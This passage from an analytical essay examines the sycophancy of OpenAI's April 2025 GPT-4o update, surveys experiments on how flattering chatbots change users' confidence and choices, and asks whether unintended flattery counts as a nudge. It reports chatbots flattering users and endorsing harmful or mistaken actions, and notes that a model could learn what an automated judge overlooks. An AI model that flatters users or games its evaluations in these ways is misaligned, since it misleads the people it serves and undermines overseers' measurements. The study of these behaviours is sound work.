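The automated tests, including those on behaviour, generally gave good results. OpenAI later concluded that the tests hadn't been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack, but also covered high-stakes questions about topics like suicide and health. Excessive praise for a well-meaning user fell into neither category. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects users' attitudes back to them, but hadn't made this work part of the release process. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but no release test tracked sycophancy.

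In the A/B test, a trial with users, OpenAI compared the new version with the existing model on users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence about whether it flattered them, because the test measured almost the same thing as the new reward signal. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, whether its answers have become better or only more pleasing.

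The remaining check, hands-on sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", didn't depend on users' approval. Some of the experienced model designers who took part said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but testers didn't explicitly flag it in these sessions, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

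OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, mainly because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's second statement, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the people who had tried the model.

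OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't proactively announce it, so users had little chance of learning about it in advance. The entry for 25 April in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes to the way it responds", meant to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. It doesn't mention the new reward signal or the testers' doubts, so a user who read it and then received lavish praise for a business plan would have had no reason to connect the two.

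### What staff knew

Later reporting suggests that the testers' warning was more specific. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

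OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH. One member told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in exaggerated language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding. The reporters place the channel before the launch decision but don't establish whether the people who made that decision had read it. The employees also gave their recollections months after the episode, when everyone knew what HH had done. Even so, several people remembered a description of the fault, independently of the official account, while OpenAI reported only an uneasy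 feeling.

The reporters also disclosed a measurement that OpenAI had mentioned only as "usage patterns". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. A company spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended it by saying that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That inference is reasonable for a spreadsheet or a search engine, but people may also return to a chatbot because it praises them, and the return rate can't separate the two reasons. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

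The habit was also older than HH. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. After the April update failed, he wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, these included GG, the version from late March that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI had described GG as more balanced, and compared with HH it may well have been. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

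### What no one chose, and what someone did

The model tended to flatter users, a reward signal probably strengthened that tendency, and OpenAI decided to release the model. "No one chose it" fairly describes only part of this.

The evidence best fits an unintended habit. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, told users in a Reddit question-and-answer session hours after the rollback that the flattery wasn't intentional and that small shifts in training can have outsized effects, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's written rules and the speed of the withdrawal support her account, and none of the employees quoted in later reporting claimed that anyone had asked for flattery. But OpenAI had asked for similar qualities. It designed ChatGPT's default personality to be supportive, and over the years the Model Behavior team had changed its voice from that of a prudent robot to that of a warm friend.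 The company acknowledged that such qualities can have unintended side effects.

OpenAI chose the reward signal, but it can reply that it didn't choose everything the signal led to, and that the signal had looked useful when staff tested it. This reply has some merit, because the update combined several changes and no one has shown that the thumbs data alone would have caused the problem. However, researchers had already described the risk. One had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Sharma and colleagues had published their evidence from preference data in 2023. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who had studied people's reliance on companion chatbots in 2020, told the New York Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her remark was about training chatbots to keep people coming back, so it applies more to the general approach than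 to this signal.

OpenAI also chose to launch the update after being warned about it. In its defence, the warning was a subjective impression that conflicted with several favourable measurements, and a company that held back every update a tester disliked would release very few. But OpenAI lacked a measurement of sycophancy because it hadn't given the test it was working on enough priority to have it ready in time. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

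OpenAI conceded that it was ultimately responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly, but how much it knew before release is still disputed. If the testers reported only that something felt off, OpenAI took a risk on a fault it had not identified. But part of the company had already identified the sycophancy if the employees' account is right, and in that case the habit was unchosen only in the sense that no one wanted it.

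Going back to GG was even more clearly a decision to keep a known habit. By Altman's own account, GG was too sycophantic, but OpenAI made it the default again because of its other strengths. This may have been the best option available that week, since an older version would have been worse at other tasks.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, drew a different lesson. He told VentureBeat that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant, and argued that a more skilful model would be harder to catch. GG, the default for about four weeks before the April update, gives this some support. OpenAI withdrew only the April version, whose flattery users found ridiculous, so complaints are a poor safeguard against flattery that people enjoy.

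### What became of the promised reforms

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process and consider an early trial for users who volunteered to give feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

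The tests appeared within about three months, in a section on sycophancy in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August. OpenAI scored each model's replies to a set of prompts resembling real use, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. A version that reasons before it answers scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were less common from gpt-5-main than from GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

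OpenAI achieved this partly by using a sycophancy score as a reward signal, so the model was now trained to avoid flattery as well as to please. This makes the results somewhat harder to interpret. If the same kind of automated judge supplies both the reward and the test score, a model can improve its score by learning what the judge overlooks. The figures from real traffic show that the model had not merely learned the test prompts, but it may still have learned what the judge overlooks. In October 2025, OpenAI expanded its release process again by adding an evaluation of emotional reliance, one of the topics it had confined to research in April.

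It is harder to tell whether a model's behaviour can now block its launch, because the public doesn't see updates that are never released. The closest case on record is a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, which OpenAI withdrew in June 2025, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring detected more flagged content. As in April, OpenAI reversed the update soon after launch, but this time software detected the problem.

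OpenAI has done less to keep its promise about release notes. Some of the many entries it has published since then are more informative than the one for April 2025. But the limitations listed in entries up to August 2026 concern matters such as audio quality in voice mode or features missing from a new model. None of the entries announcing a change in ChatGPT's conversational style lists a drawback. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational" by default and described only the benefits.

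Sometimes users learned about a habit only when OpenAI fixed it. In March 2026 the company announced that it had reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in the replies of GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI had not told users in any earlier entry that the model wrote like this, although such phrases plausibly encourage people to continue a conversation. In another entry, dated 4 February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that on 10 January it had shortened a model's thinking time, and that it had done so at one setting by mistake. The disclosure was candid, but OpenAI made it more than three weeks after the change.

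Such notes have practical limits. In August 2024, OpenAI told users that it would have liked to explain exactly how a new version's responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. A company also can't list a limitation it hasn't detected. But OpenAI could have mentioned the new reward signal in April 2025.

OpenAI also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, and they can now select a base style and adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. However, only users who suspect that the default is too warm have a reason to look for these settings.

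Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. The measure that had favoured HH therefore still mattered when the company was deciding how friendly its next models should be, though the goal doesn't show that OpenAI accepted more flattery to reach it.

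### The users who wanted it back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had just measured GPT-4o as almost three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. Paying customers objected so strongly to the removal that the company reversed it within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

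This complicates the claim that no one chose the habit. Users had received the April update without asking for it, but people who selected GPT-4o from August 2025 knew at least that it was warmer than GPT-5, and many wanted it for that reason. They may not have wanted flattery or bad advice, but GPT-4o offered no way to have the warmth without that risk.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models offered more warmth and customisation, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share may understate the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since only paid plans included the model menu when GPT-5 launched. Shortly before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users who were trying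 to recreate the model for themselves.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could still use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Developers could still reach it through the API, the interface that lets other software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models.

The Keep4o campaign to save GPT-4o was still active eight months after the model was withdrawn. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal that a supporter called BlueBeba posted on 7 October. BlueBeba asked OpenAI to release the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe. BlueBeba also complained that OpenAI had retired the model as obsolete yet considered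 it too valuable ever to release.

By then OpenAI had scheduled the oldest API version, the one from May 2024, to shut down on 23 October 2026. GPT-4o itself is due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Unless OpenAI releases the weights, outside researchers will then lose their main way of testing the model that made sycophancy widely known.

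## How sycophantic answers change what users believe and do

An influence counts as a nudge only if it shifts behaviour predictably, and flattery from a chatbot might not, because users could ignore it, see through it or react against it. The largest experiments on how sycophancy affects people used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, several months older than the update that OpenAI withdrew. The experiments show fairly consistently that sycophancy makes people surer of themselves, but there is less evidence about what they then do.

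### How often models side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots approve of what users have done or plan to do. They call this approval social sycophancy, which largely matches the validation of the person described earlier. A model can be sycophantic in this way even when it contradicts the user, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

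The team tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open-weight ones. On requests for everyday advice, human advisers approved of the user's action 39 per cent of the time. The models' average is given in the paper as 48 per cent higher. This seems to mean percentage points, so the models' approval rate would be about 87 per cent. Another set of prompts described actions that could harm the user or someone else, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models approved of 47 per cent of these actions.

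Both rates leave out replies that took no explicit side. In a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained that their automated grader was reliable on explicit approval and disapproval but not on subtler cases. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to the advice questions, less than a third, took an explicit side and were counted.

The team also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In every post the team chose, the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable", The Decoder reported.

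On average, the models cleared the author in 51 per cent of these posts. This is weaker evidence of a bias towards the user than it seems, because the preprint describes a test with two possible verdicts, and a model choosing at random would also have cleared about half of the authors. To show such a bias, the team would also need posts whose authors Reddit had cleared. The advice questions are better evidence because people also answered them and could have sided with or against the user.

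### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, registering their analysis plans in advance. In two of them, participants imagined having written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit users had condemned the writers of these posts, but GPT-4o had excused them. Participants read a reply that either approved of their conduct or agreed with the Reddit users, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing something about themselves.

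In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

| Approving reply compared with disapproving reply (points on a seven-point scale) | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
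|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, participants rated themselves in the right at about 4.2 on average with the disapproving model, close to the midpoint of the scale, and about 5.2 with the approving one. They were also about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship with the approving model. The effects may have been smaller than in the imagined conflicts because people know more and have firmer views about their own quarrels.

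The messages participants wrote to the other person suggest a similar effect. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of messages after a disapproving reply, but in only 50 per cent after an approving one. Writing an apology is closer to actual behaviour than ticking a box, although nobody sent these messages.

The effect held after the researchers accounted for participants' age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI. A warm, informal style made no detectable difference to people's judgement of the conflict. One possible explanation for the effect is that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

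Participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted the approving model 8 to 9 per cent more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

### Criticism, instructions and conduct

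The live-chat experiment compared an approving model with a disapproving one, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral model because participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral model in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. It answered without special instructions, and a second step removed any validating language. In one of their tests, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral model. Compared with the neutral model, the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less after one conversation. Blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, so this doesn't contradict the earlier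 result. But it suggests the effect of agreement alone may be smaller than it appears in the table.

Another limitation is that the researchers told the models to be sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues checked that their approving model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did, so it was not unusually approving. Still, the instruction set in advance which side the model would take in the conflict, whereas an ordinary chatbot might have sided with some participants and not others.

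In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received another sequence from a chatbot. Only 5.9 per cent found the rule when GPT-5.1 chose the sequences without being told to confirm people's guesses, compared with 29.5 per cent when it took even numbers from a random list. When it was told to confirm guesses, the rate was similarly low, at 8.4 per cent. Participants' confidence rose by comparable amounts with and without that instruction.

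Someone who guesses "numbers that increase by two" and then sees 8-10-12 learns nothing about whether the guess is too narrow, but is likely to feel surer of it. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even an ideal reasoner would make this mistake if they assumed the examples were a fair sample. The choice of examples seems to matter more than compliments, because 11.8 per cent of people found the rule with a version that praised their thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to show. The unmodified model misled people without anyone telling it to, though it might simply have continued the pattern in the user's guess, which is not flattery in the ordinary sense.

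None of these experiments checked whether people later apologised. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did record decisions before and after a conversation. Its 31 participants each considered three moral dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend about a fiancé's infidelity. They changed their choice in only 3.2 per cent of sessions, or about three of 93. Their confidence rose by 9.0 points out of 100 after active agreement and by 4.7 after a balanced reply. They also scored lower on open-minded thinking after agreement.

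If a model endorses whatever users have already decided, they should rarely change their minds. Any harm from flattery here would come from keeping people from reconsidering, and an experiment with about three changes of mind is too small to detect that.

### Novices who did not notice

People's actions are easier to measure in technical work. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs, one that predicted incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each, without knowing that one was more sycophantic.

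The team scored the repairs on a scale from 0 per cent, meaning no improvement, to 100 per cent, meaning all the errors were fixed. Students averaged 49.3 per cent with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8 per cent with the more sycophantic one. They brought mistaken ideas to both at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree. But the more sycophantic chatbot tended to confirm their mistakes, so students using it spent more time on fixes that didn't help. One student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

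Students nevertheless rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting or the depth of explanations, and only seven described anything like sycophancy. Some students thought they had got worse answers because they had asked worse questions. A user who believes this will try to write better prompts and has no reason to discount the chatbot's agreement.

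The sample was small and the scores varied widely. The comparison also favored the less sycophantic chatbot, because a hidden step used the solutions to identify, for both chatbots, which of the student's beliefs were probably wrong. An ordinary chatbot has no such help, so removing its sycophancy would probably improve results less. Correction also didn't always work. One student rejected accurate advice about the income program and rated the chatbot unreliable because of it.

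Users may notice some forms of sycophancy more easily than others. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research by Sun and Wang, who found that people often recognise excessive flattery. But when a model moved subtly towards their opinion in a neutral tone, many thought it more authentic.

### Three weeks of agreement

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice do so more than once. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks, in the strongest test so far of lasting effects. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving a questionable plan, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

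When they wanted advice, people with the sycophantic model still preferred friends and family to the model, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 points against 5.70. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory.

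The drop in satisfaction may come from comparing other people with the chatbot. The neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by the chatbot than by other people, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13. Participants didn't feel significantly less understood by the people around them, but those people may have seemed less special once a chatbot could offer nearly the same feeling with no effort. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

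The sycophantic model had no significant effect on how much time its users spent with others, how intellectually humble they were or whether they considered themselves better than average. It also made no difference to their emotional well-being over the three weeks, although they felt better right after each conversation than people in the other groups did.

The model in this study did not retain information between conversations, but many commercial chatbots do. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model. The study's three weeks of separate conversations may therefore understate the effects of using a chatbot for months.

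In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025 and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies for emotional support. The researchers argue against removing sycophancy altogether. The posts show what people want and how they feel, but not whether they are better off later. Other users in the same discussions compared their need for validation to an addiction.

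Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy. The researchers selected these cases for harm and had no comparison group, so they can't say how often delusional spirals happen or whether the chatbots' agreement caused them. The small average effects in the three-week study do not rule out severe effects on a few people.

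### How approval returns as training data

Users' preferences in these experiments also matter for training. When a developer rewards a model for thumbs-up clicks, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and users approve of replies that take their side, the next version gives more of those replies and gets more approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who counted only their choices would not see the reasons behind them and would conclude that the sycophantic model was better.

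People who enjoy agreement may supply more than their share of the ratings. Suppose 55 of 100 users like an agreeable chatbot and visit five days a week, while the other 45 would prefer more criticism and visit four days a week. If everyone rates one answer per visit, the first group provides 275 of the 455 weekly ratings, or about 60 per cent.

Ratings can fail to reveal sycophancy even when users have no preference for flattery. The students in the debugging experiment rated both chatbots as equally helpful, although the sycophantic one had barely improved their programs. A reward signal based on those ratings would not have penalised that chatbot, so it could not have counteracted any other pressure towards agreement.

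There is evidence for each step of this loop, but no published study has followed it through a full round of training with real users' ratings. Developers can interrupt the loop, as OpenAI did when it began to use a sycophancy score as a reward signal. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will give developers enough reason to do this, because agreement attracts users. The protests over the removal of GPT-4o lend some support to their view. Asking users which answer was most objective, instead of which they preferred, may not solve the problem, because some participants in the live chat described the model that was instructed to agree with them as "objective".

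### Flattery without a motive

Ryu and colleagues suggest that people are sceptical of human flattery because the flatterer, such as a salesperson, may want something from them. A chatbot with no apparent self-interest could therefore influence people without putting them on guard. The study did not test this idea, since all the participants knew they were talking to an AI.

*Machine talk* (Chai, Li and Huang, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of whether suspecting a motive makes flattery less welcome. In five studies of shopping, consumers were more receptive to flattery from service robots than from people, but preferred sincere praise from people. They saw human flattery as self-serving and saw no motive behind the robot's. When the researchers drew attention to the robot's thought processes, consumers attributed more of a motive to it and came to favour praise over flattery. These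 results support the idea, but they concern how shoppers receive compliments, not whether flattery changes someone's mind about a quarrel.

In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which did measure people's judgement, participants read the same reply labelled as coming from either a human or an AI adviser. If people discounted human flattery more, approval should have influenced them more when they thought it came from an AI. The researchers found no significant difference in its influence, and participants trusted the supposed human more. However, this person was a stranger with nothing to gain from flattering them, so participants had little reason to suspect a motive.

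Researchers have tested parts of the hypothesis, but not whether a chatbot's flattery is more influential because the chatbot has no motive for it. A better experiment would keep the reply the same, vary what the adviser stood to gain and measure whether people still wanted to apologise. Researchers could also tell some participants that the company behind the chatbot benefits when they return. Users may be right that the model has nothing to gain from them but overlook the company's interest in keeping them as customers.

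People who suspect a chatbot of sycophancy might still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), warnings about sycophancy lowered users' trust in a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. The paper also cites earlier research in which flattery still affected people who recognised it as insincere.

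## Whether an influence that no one chose can be a nudge

In the experiments, flattery had two marks of a nudge. It made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise, and it took no options away. But many philosophers think a nudge also needs a nudger, and it is hard to identify one behind the chatbot's praise for the novelty business, since apparently no one at OpenAI had set flattery as a goal.

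### Five definitions and one reply

Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys define nudges as "deliberate changes in people's choice architectures", made to influence behaviour through non-rational psychological mechanisms. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, quotes this definition and a looser one from Yashar Saghai, which begins "A nudges B" and so requires an agent but doesn't mention an intention. Thaler and Sunstein's phrase "any aspect of the choice architecture", which Sunstein repeats in *Misconceptions about nudges*, requires neither. Parmer's own definition doesn't require a designer either.

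| Definition | What a nudge requires | The reply about the novelty business |
|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Sunstein | A feature that predictably alters behaviour, leaves options and incentives alone, and is easy to avoid | A nudge |
| Engelen and Nys | A deliberate change, made to influence people | Not a nudge |
| Hansen | An attempt to influence people that makes use of their biases or habits | Not a nudge |
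| Saghai | An agent who makes a choice more likely by triggering quick, shallow thinking | A nudge only if OpenAI or the model counts as the agent |
| Parmer | A feature that lets people use a mental shortcut they already tend to use | Probably a nudge |

Whether an influence counts as a nudge under Thaler and Sunstein's definition doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen its effect, because an effect can be predictable even if nobody has predicted it yet.

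Saghai's definition is harder to apply. OpenAI trained the model and the model wrote the praise, so either might be the "A" who nudges. But Saghai also requires that the person can easily resist A's "attempt" to get her to do something. An attempt normally has an aim, so the word implies some of the intention that the rest of the definition leaves out.

Parmer divides nudging into three parts: the nudge, being nudged, and the nudged action. For example, one common shortcut is to do nothing when you lack the information for an informed choice. A pre-set default is a nudge because it makes this shortcut possible. Someone who concludes that she lacks the information has triggered the shortcut, and Parmer says that she is then nudged. If she leaves the default in place, that is a nudged action.

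A student in the debugging experiment described a similar rule of following the chatbot when in doubt. Following such a rule, a user who felt unable to judge the market for the novelty business might have relied on the reply's recommendation and invested. Another user might have dismissed it, in which case the nudge was there but had no effect.

This verdict is only probable, because Parmer does not count plain information, or most efforts to make a consideration stand out, as nudges. Those give people material for a decision, whereas a nudge makes a way of deciding available. A recommendation fits this description of a nudge more easily than a bare compliment does.

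Mongin and Cozic argue that the word "nudge" covers three separate properties, none of which implies another. A nudge may redirect choices by slightly changing the conditions of choice, use failures of rationality as an instrument, or reduce the bad effects of those failures. The reply had the first property but lacked the third, because it encouraged a mistake. Whether it had the second depends on whether something without intentions can use an instrument.

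Hansen has a practical reason for insisting on intention. In earlier work, he and Jespersen feared that the debate would neglect responsibility if every accidental influence counted as a nudge. They argued that "nudge" should be primarily a verb for something people do. We can say that a woman unintentionally poisoned someone, but that use derives from the ordinary one, in which the poisoning is intentional.

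Parmer starts instead from critics' worry that nudges work through processes that aren't rational. Whether a process is rational depends on how it works, which is the same with or without a designer. Parmer therefore thinks a definition of nudges should start with how they work rather than with who designed them.

Distinguishing the noun "nudge" from the verb "to nudge" would meet both concerns. Unintended flattery can be a nudge because it is a feature of the situation with a predictable effect, even though no one is nudging the user. The definition then doesn't settle who is responsible for the effect. Ivanković and Moles would decide that by asking who can reliably predict it.

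### Falsehood, praise and omission

Unlike Carolyn's arrangement of food trays, a chatbot's sentences have content. Sunstein has written that providing information "is certainly a nudge". Hansen disagrees, applying a test from Thaler and Sunstein's own book, which contrasts real people, called Humans, with imaginary agents who always choose rationally, called Econs. A nudge changes what Humans do, but Econs would ignore it. Econs respond to facts and sound arguments, so by this test neither is a nudge.

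By the same test, many false statements aren't nudges either. Suppose the chatbot had invented a survey in which most shoppers wanted the novelty sticks. An Econ with good reason to trust the chatbot would also have become more willing to invest. The survey is misinformation, and the user needs a correction more than an easy way to avoid the survey.

Hansen counts fallacious arguments as nudges, because an Econ would see through them. Reminders also count, and they work by drawing attention to something the person already knew. Tone and emphasis can work in a similar way. If a reply has three paragraphs on possible profits and mentions the risk of losing everything in its last line, an Econ has all the information, but a hurried reader may remember only the profits.

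An omission works like a nudge if the reply leaves out a risk that the user knows about but isn't thinking of, because an Econ would remember it. It doesn't if the user has never heard of the risk, because an Econ in the user's place wouldn't know about it either. The number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths studied was closer to the second case, since it could mislead even an ideal reasoner.

Praise is the most difficult case. Parmer discusses the similar case of the smiling and frowning faces that some utilities print on energy bills to show how a household compares with its neighbours. The faces give people information by showing approval or disapproval, but they probably also produce a feeling that motivates people to use less energy. The word "genius" likewise conveys approval and produces a motivating feeling.

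The more often a chatbot praises bad plans, the less its praise tells the user about whether a plan is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan in five is good. A frank adviser praises 90 per cent of good plans and 10 per cent of bad ones, so its praise raises the chance that a plan is good from 20 to 69 per cent. A flatterer praises 90 per cent of good plans and 80 per cent of bad ones, so its praise raises that chance only to 22 per cent.

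An Econ who knew these rates would hardly react to the flatterer, but one who mistook the flatterer for the frank adviser would be far too optimistic, like anyone else. Undisclosed flattery therefore resembles misinformation, even when it consists entirely of opinions. If flattery still influences a user who knows the rates, that remaining influence works like a nudge.

### Why critics care who is behind a nudge

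Defenders of nudging often point out that every choice takes place in some setting, so people will face good or bad influences whatever a government does. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch reply that intention still matters. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, quotes their claim that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if choices that nobody shaped would have been just as flawed. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their related objection to policies that take advantage of people's psychological foibles for their own good. Both objections concern how one person treats another, so they don't apply to an influence that no one chose.

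In an example from Parmer, a grocer puts poor but profitable snacks by the entrance and better ones near the tills, knowing that many shoppers take the first acceptable thing they see. The shoppers are reasoning normally, and the grocer relies on that to steer them towards his own ends. Parmer considers this manipulative. Suppose instead that a delivery driver happened to leave the same snacks by the entrance. The shoppers go home with the same poor snacks, but nobody has used their reasoning for profit. On Hausman and Welch's view, unintended flattery, like the driver's snacks, lacks one wrong that a chosen nudge involves, though it may do as much harm.

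Schmidt turns the objection into one about power. A person or group holds alien control over someone if it has the power to influence that person's life and the person doesn't control that power. The idea comes from republican political philosophy, particularly Philip Pettit's, which holds that such power makes people unfree even if its holder never uses it. Interference is acceptable, however, if the person affected controls it. For example, someone who wants to eat less sugar might give a partner the key to the sweet cupboard, on condition of getting it back at 24 hours' notice. The partner then locks the cupboard without imposing anything.

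Schmidt agrees with Hausman and Welch that only an intentional nudge can impose someone's will. But a developer can still have alien control over users without intending to nudge them, because such control depends on what the developer is able to do. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it less flattering, users had no more say in the change than in the earlier faulty update. The correction was welcome, but republicans don't think a welcome use of uncontrolled power makes that power acceptable.

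This argument is weaker against a company than against a government, because people can stop using ChatGPT more easily than they can leave a country. Schmidt still worries about companies, and argues that governments should nudge more, under democratic control, partly to contain the power of firms that nudge opaquely. If that is right, the fact that no one chose the flattery removes the complaint about the flattery itself, but not the complaint about who controls the chatbot.

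### Manipulation without a plan to manipulate

Another grocer might try twenty layouts, record the sales and keep the most profitable one without asking why it works. The snacks end up by the entrance because that layout made the most money, even though the grocer didn't plan to exploit anyone's habits. Preference training similarly favours whatever earns a high score, and developers often don't know why a given answer earns one.

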